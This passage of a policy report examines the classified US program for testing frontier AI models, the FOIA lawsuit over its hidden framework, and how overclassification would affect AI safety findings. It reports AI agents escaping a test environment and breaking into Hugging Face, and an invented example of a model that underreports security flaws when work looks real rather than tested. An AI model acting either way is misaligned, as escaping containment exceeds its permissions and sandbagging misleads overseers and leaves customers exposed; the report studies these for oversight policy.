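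The effort also slowed work on the existing rules for controlled unclassified information. Many agencies paused or delayed that work because they expected new rules, which never came. Agencies were supposed to finish their policies by the end of 2020, but only half had done so by late 2024. The pandemic caused some of the delay.

In March 2025 President Trump told agencies to look for rules that led to more classification than critical national security interests required. They had 45 days to report to the White House budget office and recommend changes, according to ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*. The instruction was part of an order mainly about sharing unclassified data to find waste and fraud. It relied on the agencies, which value secrecy, to criticize their own rules.

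No new government-wide classification rules have followed, and President Obama's 2009 order remains in force. In August 2025, ISOO's director wrote to the president that his office was working with National Security Council staff and looked forward to carrying out any reforms the president ordered. In its May 2026 report, the PIDB was still planning to develop recommendations.

Presidents have been much more effective when they wanted particular records released. Aftergood, whose work Lin summarizes, argues that agencies sometimes declassify information to gain legitimacy, calm critics or correct mistakes. His examples include files on the Kennedy assassination and on the 1947 Roswell crash, which some people believe involved a flying saucer. The same reasoning applies to presidents, who can also overrule agencies that object.

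In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to prepare the full release of files on the assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. In May 2026 the Pentagon began releasing several agencies' files on unidentified flying objects. Some dated from the late 1940s, according to ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026), so they were long past the usual 25-year deadline for declassification. The Pentagon released a sixth batch on September 18, according to CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026).

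In April 2025 officials told the PIDB that these records required work by many agencies, more resources and a secure, shared review system. About a year later, agencies made six releases in 19 weeks. They may already have done much of the preparation, and the number of releases is a poor guide to how much information was new. Still, the speed suggests that agencies can cooperate when their leaders want them to.

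The releases about elections show the danger of relying on a leader's interest. DiMolfetta traces them to Tulsi Gabbard, the former director of national intelligence, whose office published documents that it described as evidence that intelligence officials had tried to undermine Trump's 2016 victory. On July 1, 2026, Trump said that Gabbard's temporary successor, Bill Pulte, had wide permission to declassify records, including any on the 2020 election, according to Reuters' *Trump urges acting spy chief to declassify records, including on 2020 election* (2026). A White House task force was already collecting thousands of pages, mostly about that election.

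The next day, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Pulte that the project appeared to be a partisan effort to support false claims. They also complained that his office had not released a redacted version of its assessment of foreign threats to the 2024 election. The law requires publication within 60 days of the end of a federal election cycle, and the classified assessment was by then more than 17 months old. The Democrats are the president's political opponents, but whatever his motives, the administration was withholding an assessment that the law required it to publish while preparing files that he wanted.

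The files released in mid-July added detail about China's collection of US voter data but did not change the intelligence agencies' rejection of the president's claims about the 2020 election, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims*. One document concluded that election systems "would be difficult to manipulate", according to ABC News' *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026). Publishing the files was useful even if the motive was political, because reporters could compare them with the president's statements. Reporters had no similar way to check what the task force had left out.

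Former intelligence officials also worried about how Pulte would choose what to release. One told DiMolfetta that Pulte might skip the usual consultation with the agencies that produced the records. Another warned that people thinking of helping the United States might go to the British instead, because they could no longer trust Washington to keep their information secret. An automatic deadline carries less of this risk, since agencies can claim exemptions for living sources before it arrives. It also applies both to files that would embarrass the president and to files that would help him.

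## The US government's classified testing of frontier AI models

While efforts to rewrite the general classification rules stalled, the US government began creating new secrets about commercial AI. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies own these models, but the government can classify its tests and their results because it produces them.

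The order is public, and a lawsuit has produced court papers and a list of withheld records. Most other information about the program comes from news reports citing unnamed officials and meeting participants.

### What the order allows

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a set of tasks on which testers score a model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not describe the tests or give the threshold. It covers only cyber abilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make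 a model "covered".

Second, the departments had to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. A company can ask the government whether a new model is covered. If it is, the company can let officials use it starting 30 days before its first outside customers get it, under rules that protect the company's trade secrets. The company and the government then choose "trusted partners" to get the model before everyone else, such as an electric utility that wants to find weaknesses in its own network. The order includes no procedure for a model that officials consider too dangerous to release.

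It also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this disclaimer applies only to the section on testing, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

The government used one of those powers ten days later. On June 12 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the nonprofit's lawsuit over the program, no agency had ever used that authority to control access to an AI model. The government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again before the department lifted all the controls on June 30. In late June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also limited its newest models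 to partners the government had vetted, at the government's request and without any public order.

These events happened before the framework existed, but they affect how voluntary it is in practice. A company that declines a review knows that the Commerce Department has already halted a competitor's models with ninety minutes' notice. There is no public evidence that officials have used this as a threat.

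### A finished framework that stayed unpublished

The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later, an unnamed official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The official told reporters that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

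An agency does not have to publish every unclassified document, but if someone requests one under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency needs a legal reason to refuse.

Some of the contents leaked. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarizes press reports based on accounts from people briefed about White House meetings. According to these reports, a covered model must be closed, meaning others can't download it, and must have abilities that could threaten national security. The model would spend up to 30 days in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees would face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model.

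Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption for open models, which anyone can download. The exemption is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities before release, because nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company can switch off a closed one, as Anthropic did in June. Protect Democracy's court filings (2026) cited an August article by Mark MacCarthy arguing that the review should cover open models too. Officials can at least test an open model after its release without asking the developer.

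In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA wants access to every model, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Under the order, the government seeks early access only to covered models. Wider access makes some sense, because the agency can't tell whether a model passes the threshold without testing it. But the order gives the agency no power to force a company to hand over a model.

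### The records request and the lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July. Companies and the government use the clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software weaknesses. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

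The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, told Protect Democracy that it would need more than 20 days to answer the group's request because it had limited resources. The White House science office told the group to send its request another way. Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on September 1, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

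The science office then sent 132 pages within two weeks. The writer Gary Marcus received a copy and published some of the pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that officials had blacked out almost everything. The pages revealed little except that Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

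The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index of withheld records that came with the government's October 30 letter. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full.

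| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| Draft of the executive order, May 24 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

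The first row conflicts with the official's remark in August, because the national security exemption protects only properly classified information. The official may have been wrong or may have meant that most of the framework was unclassified, or officials may have classified it later. The 2009 order on classification lets an agency classify undisclosed information after someone requests it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. If only a few lines are secret, such as a reference to a threshold, the government could normally black out those lines and release the rest unless another exemption applied. The government told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

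The letter also describes the expected harm as "grave damage to national security". That wording matches neither the standard for Secret nor the one for Top Secret, so readers can't tell from it how sensitive officials consider the framework. It may be loose drafting.

The draft order in the second row is the only record that the government identified as covering the program's legal authority. The messages in the third row began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners while still writing the rules. If those messages contain classified information, any company employees who read them should have had security clearances.

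Protect Democracy got its answer 12 weeks after its request, much faster than a typical appeal to ISCAP. But the lawsuit has so far produced a list of documents, not their contents. A judge could read the seven-page framework in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

### The report of rejected models

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 6, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and that it was not entirely clear why officials kept this heavier regulation hidden.

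VandeHei, a co-founder of the news outlet Axios, named no models, companies, dates or sources for this claim, and he did not explain what a rejection involves. Officials might have issued another export-control directive, refused to approve trusted partners, or asked a company to wait and got its agreement. Some of the "several" could be cases that were already public, since the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline in June. That episode makes the report plausible, but a single unsourced sentence is not enough to establish how often the government blocks models or whether companies feel able to refuse.

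If the report is right, the program goes further than the order's text. A company can decline a voluntary review, but a rejection it must obey works much like the denial of a license. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", almost the same phrase Protect Democracy used in its complaint three months earlier. But Protect Democracy considers the secrecy a threat to accountability, while VandeHei called the government's recent handling of AI "smart, proactive thinking".

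The same article suggests that the government's control has limits. The administration asked the leading labs to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption, but VandeHei could not establish whether they all complied.

### The case for secrecy and the critics' reply

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A benchmark for hacking may contain working attacks on real software. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them to avoid the review, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the labs' most sensitive research. He considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skills to test top models, and the agency has long kept its best tools highly classified.

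Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The government told Protect Democracy that it had taken the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. A competitor could use such a list to approach those customers. The order also promises to protect developers' intellectual property, and few companies would hand over an unreleased model without that protection.

These arguments are weaker for the framework's procedures. Publishing a rule that gives officials 30 days with a model, or that sets out who can become a trusted partner, would not reveal any test questions. Protect Democracy asked only for material of this kind, and argues in its complaint that without it Congress cannot oversee the program, courts cannot review it, and excluded companies cannot learn why they were left out.

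The companies that reviewed the draft also have an advantage over those that did not. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The exemption for open models reduces the harm to them, but a smaller company that sells a closed model would still have to guess the rules. Customers have a similar problem, since a bank that is not a trusted partner may not know that its competitor has access to a better tool for finding security flaws.

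Secrecy also makes favoritism harder to detect. Allen cites the administration's past treatment of AI companies as a reason not to trust it to choose partners fairly. Protect Democracy is the government's opponent in court, and nobody has shown that officials have misused the framework. But outsiders can't check for misuse without the selection criteria and the list of partners, and the government has withheld both.

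In September more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished that month. An article that Protect Democracy submitted to the court warns that a process based on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance".

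Protect Democracy contrasts the government's silence with the response to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. Protect Democracy argues that evaluators cannot tell whether the government's review checks for this kind of failure. The order does not require such a check. Its benchmark measures what a model can do, whereas the Hugging Face incident also showed what agents might do without permission.

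Congress faced a similar problem with GOLD EAGLE, because members had to decide whether to keep legal protections for a program whose terms the government had not made public. The clearinghouse appears to depend on the 2015 law, which protects companies from liability when they share cybersecurity information, and a senior official acknowledged that the effort would be in trouble if the law lapsed. The law's protections were due to expire on September 30, and in August the Senate voted to extend them to December 11.

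### One agency sets the standard and applies it

Publishing the framework would not show whether the classified tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order gives the other two departments a part in developing the benchmark, and the director must consult several officials. But they all work for the executive branch, and the director makes the final decision.

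Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60. A software fault makes ten of the tasks impossible. A model that would otherwise have solved 65 tasks, including seven of those ten, now scores 58 and does not receive the designation. The company has no reason to complain, and outside researchers cannot find the fault because they cannot see the test. A second team that ran the same tasks independently would have a good chance of noticing it.

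The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint such a team from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable.

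These centers would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work, so an assessor might hesitate to tell the agency that its benchmark was flawed. The assessors would also work in secret, so the public would have to trust them as it now has to trust the NSA. Still, they could catch technical errors without exposing the tests.

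The federation also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified for early access to a model. An applicant that met the criteria but was turned down would have grounds to ask why.

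## How the incentives would apply to secret AI work

No study has measured how officials classify information inside a frontier AI program, so any prediction is an inference from how they handled older secrets. Most of those secrets belonged to the government from the start, whereas frontier models belong to companies that replace them within months, so the pattern of overclassification may only partly carry over.

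### A tester's finding becomes a secret

In an invented example, an NSA employee tests a company's unreleased model in March 2027. She gives it 200 programs that control electrical equipment, each with one security flaw that her team planted, and asks it to list the flaws. She runs every program 50 times with a note that the job is a test and 50 times with one that the equipment is in use. The model reports the flaw in 95% of the runs labeled as tests but only 60% of those labeled as real work. It evidently leaves out some flaws that it is able to find when the work looks real. A power company that trusted the test scores would think its network was much safer than it was.

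Only part of this needs protection. The planted flaws could help someone attack real equipment, and the scores might offer clues to the classified threshold for a covered model. But a plain warning that the model underreports flaws in real work would mostly help its customers.

The tester has no original classification authority. Under the 2009 order on classification, she must protect the information and send it to an agency with that authority, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Executive Order 14409 gives officials only 30 days with a model before its first outside customers get it, so even if she found the behavior on the first day, the decision might arrive just as the company was releasing the model.

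The program manager deciding whether to classify the warning sees a 5% chance that making it public would do harm, since an attacker might look for utilities that had relied on the AI model. In the earlier decision model, he classifies anything with more than about a 1% chance of harm, so he would classify this warning. The public's threshold for the radar report was about 33%, and it should be higher here because many customers depend on the AI model. If needless secrecy does the public 60 units of harm instead of 10, and a harmful release still does 20, the public's threshold rises to 75%. The manager's threshold stays at 1% because the extra harm falls on the customers.

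He does run one risk that the Navy division head did not. If attackers break into a power company through a flaw that the model left out, investigators may ask who knew. But he can protect himself by sending a Secret memo to his superiors and the Department of Homeland Security, which shows that he warned someone even though it doesn't warn the power company.

The manager's agency has its own reason to keep the finding secret. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and a company that reads about its model's faults in the newspaper may not submit its next one. The 2009 order forbids classifying information to spare an organization embarrassment, but it allows classifying the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the manager can cite that category. He classifies the whole finding as Secret until March 2052.

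### From one finding to 20,000 logs

The marking then spreads much as it did from the radar report, only faster, because software writes most of the new records.

| Record | Where the marking comes from | What needs protection | Secret until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 test programs, 2027 | The manager's decision | The planted flaws | 2052 |
| 20,000 run logs, 2027 | Software that marks every log like the test programs | Passages that describe the flaws | 2052 |
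| Report to Homeland Security, 2027 | The logs | A few examples of flaws | 2052 |
| Contractor's notes, 2028 | The report, and an intelligence paper that stays secret until 2053 | Nothing | 2053 |

The contractor trains testers at other agencies. Her notes describe a simple way to catch the behavior by giving a model the same job with and without a sign that it is a test. Any developer could use this advice, and it reveals nothing about electrical equipment. But she took it from a paragraph marked Secret, so she copied the marking and the later of the dates on her two sources.

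Suppose a university researcher suspects such a report exists and requests it in 2028. The NSA wrote it, Homeland Security added comments, the Energy Department supplied details of the equipment, and the CIA contributed a paragraph on foreign hackers. If each agency independently clears 80% of records, as in the earlier referral example, the four would agree to release only 41%. The developer might also object that the report reveals confidential business information. If it objected to a fifth of such records, the share would fall to 33%.

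If the developer replaces its leading model every six months, it will have released two more models before the agency's one-year deadline for answering the request, and about 50 by 2052. Once nobody runs the old model, a description of its faults is less useful to an attacker. It may remain useful to developers for longer, because training later models in the same way may produce the same behavior. But an attack that exploits the old model may also work on its successors, so an agency could not safely release everything as soon as a model is retired.

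The power company needs the finding most, but it has no clearance. The developer's engineers need it before they train the next model. If the NSA briefs one cleared executive, that executive cannot share the details with uncleared colleagues. Other developers, outside evaluators and allied governments' testers could also look for the behavior if they knew about it. The 9/11 Commission's objection to "need to know" applies here because the manager cannot tell in advance which of the model's customers will rely on it for security. The government has withheld its testing framework, so the public does not know whether testers must tell even the developer what they find.

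### Companies can find the same thing

The Navy controlled nearly everything anyone knew about its radar, but a developer has its own copy of the model and can run a similar test. If its staff found the behavior without using government information, the manager's decision would not stop them from publishing it. They might want to publish it to warn customers, impress researchers they hope to hire, or show that they take safety seriously.

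Rivals can discover the behavior too. If there were a 50% chance each year that someone else would find and publish it, the chance that it would stay unknown for five years would be about 3%. Once it was published, a marking that lasts until 2052 would mostly restrict people with clearances, who could not discuss it even though others could.

Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers and talk to former colleagues. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) called Silicon Valley gossip a surprisingly reliable guide to coming advances in AI.

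However, companies don't always favor openness. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff suspected of talking to the government. This is a single anonymous account, but a company has reason to keep quiet about a fault that would drive customers away. In the invented example, the developer and the NSA might both prefer silence, in which case the developer's freedom to publish wouldn't help anyone.

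### The encryption warnings of December 2026

A real case soon tested how long an AI discovery could stay secret. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement revealing that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies promptly told the government, then consulted it on what to disclose and when. VandeHei reports that the private discussions between the administration and the labs began in the summer.

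The NSA asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered research on cryptography, according to unnamed sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November.

The public learned about the matter through a confusing week of announcements. On November 30 Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and it was unrelated to the weaknesses the labs had reported privately. Two days later the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that a separate government statement said the companies' discoveries did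 not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies and the administration issued coordinated statements on December 5, partly to calm people.

The case supports the argument about rediscovery, because two competitors separately found weaknesses within a few months, in mathematics that researchers in other countries can study just as easily. The joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

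But the findings stayed secret for months, and the most dangerous part of them is still secret. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They and the government disclosed that some encryption is weaker than people believed and explained how to fix it. Network owners can act on that without knowing how the attack works. The manager in the invented example could have divided his finding in the same way.

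Outsiders can't calculate how much harm the delay did, because the dates are secret. If the discoveries came in August, network owners could have started replacing vulnerable encryption up to four months earlier. That is a substantial delay, given that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own by mid-2027. But an early warning might have helped attackers work out where to look, and officials needed some time to check the findings and prepare advice.

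The NSA chose to warn the public, and VandeHei reported that it did so sooner than even the companies had anticipated. Its own interests may explain why. The agency is responsible for protecting classified and military networks, and it could not get thousands of operators and suppliers to change their encryption without telling them why. News of a pause at OpenAI had also reached the press two days before the warning. By then, silence would have hurt the officials' own interests. A finding about one AI model's behavior that had not become public would put much less pressure on them to disclose it.

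### How company staff could come under the old penalties

The NSA is considering proposals that would make the labs more like its own offices. According to Geo News, people in the AI industry might need government clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency would get a first look at significant codebreaking findings. The proposals would also limit what commercial users could do with AI in cryptography. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

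Researchers who needed a clearance would face the same lopsided penalties as officials, since they could lose the clearance, and with it the job, for publishing too much. One source warned that officials might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and then bar them from reading it.

Security clearances alone would not let the government classify a company's mathematics, because the 2009 order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A government contract could give it that control, and state ownership certainly would. The order exempts basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, but research on breaking codes would hardly qualify for that exemption.

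The incentives inside AI labs may currently lead to too little protection of information. In an interview with Harris and Harris, a former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders neglected security because nobody would fire them for it, while falling behind in the race would lose them power and glory. The researcher acknowledged having no direct knowledge of their thinking. If the guess is right, lab staff who moved into a classified program would go from fearing exposure too little to fearing it too much.

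The number of people affected would depend on which jobs required a clearance. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on protecting models, argued that only small groups need to work under the strictest isolation. Most lab work does not require direct access to the full model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run. If 100 employees out of 5,000 needed clearances, the old penalties would apply to 2% of the staff. If everyone who used classified test results needed one, the penalties could apply to most of the people who work on safety.

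A broad clearance requirement would also leave fewer people able to notice when information is classified needlessly. Background checks can take months or years, which may be longer than a leading model stays in use. By one measure, almost half of top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might never get a clearance.

### The case for a guarded project, and its critics

Some writers expect or want secrecy to go much further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would begin to automate AI research and might become superintelligent, far exceeding human ability, before 2030. In Harris and Harris's summary, he expected security agencies to recognize the stakes suddenly. Proposals that had seemed outrageous would then reach the president, from locking down the labs to nationalizing their research.

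Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a national project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. In earlier research, insiders had told them that foreign governments regularly stole model weights. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources and is hard to check, but they also cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms.

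The risk that model weights will be stolen is a much stronger reason for secrecy than most agencies can offer. An adversary that copies the weights has the model itself, without the cost of training it, whereas one that learns a radar's range still has to build a boat and get it into the harbor. The weights may take up terabytes, but someone with unrestricted access can copy them easily, and nobody can take the copy back. Harris and Harris describe a scenario in which China watches an American lab approach superintelligence, steals what it needs, sabotages the lab's remaining work and finishes the job at home.

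Offensive cyber methods also need protection, because an attack on a rival's network may stop working once the rival learns of it. Harris and Harris want a national project to quickly use new AI abilities to disrupt adversaries' projects. Even a general description of such an operation could warn its target. So an official who withholds information about weights or attack methods because of a 1% risk may be serving the public well.

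This argument is a much weaker reason to hide the tester's warning. A power company can learn that a model underreports flaws without receiving the weights or a working attack. But one program would hold all three kinds of information on the same network, and a cautious official would find it easiest to treat them alike.

Harris and Harris recognize that secrecy would concentrate power. They want safeguards similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. Those safeguards would also operate largely in secret, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether they worked.

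Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, explains why in *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies already make many decisions out of public view, and AI systems reach their outputs in ways that even their users may not understand. When an agency relies on such a system, lawmakers and judges have to get past both the secrecy and the opacity to learn whether a decision was lawful and sound. Deeks focuses mainly on how agencies use AI, but the problem also applies to how they test it. A congressional aide with clearance could read the manager's memo and still be unable to judge the test, and most researchers who could judge it would lack clearance.

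Other critics doubt that a guarded project would achieve its goals. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI could provoke China into sabotaging it. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to a remote government site. The security expert Christopher Soghoian, who told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," objected to the NSA's proposed rules on cryptography on similar grounds, arguing that foreign companies could freely do the research that Americans could not.

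A pause can also use up the lead it is meant to protect. One of the sources in the Geo News article said the cryptography pause delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. By those figures, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the lead. This assumes that Chinese labs kept working on the same problems and were equally close behind in cryptography, which nobody has shown.

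These critics have a better case against controlling discoveries than against guarding model weights. Another lab can rediscover a mathematical result on its own, but it would have to spend heavily on training to reproduce a particular model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended government control even over codebreaking research, calling it a special case because the government has such a strong interest in encryption.

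### Rules to set at the start

A new program has no backlog and no old markings to copy, so its designers could easily avoid some familiar problems. They could start by setting short expiry dates for classification. Test results, for example, could stop being secret after 18 months unless an official renewed the classification and gave written reasons. With a new model every six months, the tester's finding would come out after three more models instead of 50. Planted flaws and attack methods could have later expiry dates.

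Officials might renew everything out of habit, much as they stopped setting dates when President Reagan's order let them. Limiting each finding to one renewal would help, but the rule about copying dates could still keep findings secret for longer. The contractor's notes, for example, would stay secret until 2053 because they also drew on an intelligence paper. To avoid this, testers would have to describe a model's behavior in a separate document that used no other classified source. Someone would also have to move expired records off the classified network, because the public cannot read them there even after they lose their classification.

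A separate rule for safety findings could require the program to tell the developer and publish a short warning within 30 days after testers confirmed that a model's behavior could harm its users. The warning would leave out the test tasks and methods. The December announcements on encryption show that the government can warn people without giving away an attack. They also show the main risk, which is that a warning with so little detail can alarm people without telling them how worried to be.

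Officials could evade such a rule by calling a finding a cyber capability, which the program would keep secret, instead of a safety problem. The tester's result is arguably both. A company might also stop submitting models if bad news about them became public within a month. Letting it use those 30 days to fix the fault would make the rule more acceptable, but customers would remain exposed in the meantime.

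A reviewer outside the program could settle disputes about what to release. The job would be small compared with overseeing the whole classification system. If the program tested 24 models a year and made 20 significant findings about each, spending a day on every finding would take 480 working days, the work of about two full-time people. The reviewer should have the power to order a release, because the Public Interest Declassification Board has shown how slowly advice alone can work.

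An outside reviewer would still need a clearance and would depend on the program for information, so staff could leave an awkward finding out of the file. The reviewer would also face blame for a harmful release, and might become as cautious as the manager. Automatically releasing a finding after 60 days without a decision would counter that caution, but it could expose a real secret if the reviewer fell behind.

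Independent reviewers could check a random sample of the program's secret findings, as described earlier for ISOO, starting in its first year, before overclassifying became a habit. The program could then publish the share of findings that were needlessly secret without revealing any of them. Its managers would have a reason to resist, because a high figure would embarrass them and a low one would bring them little credit.
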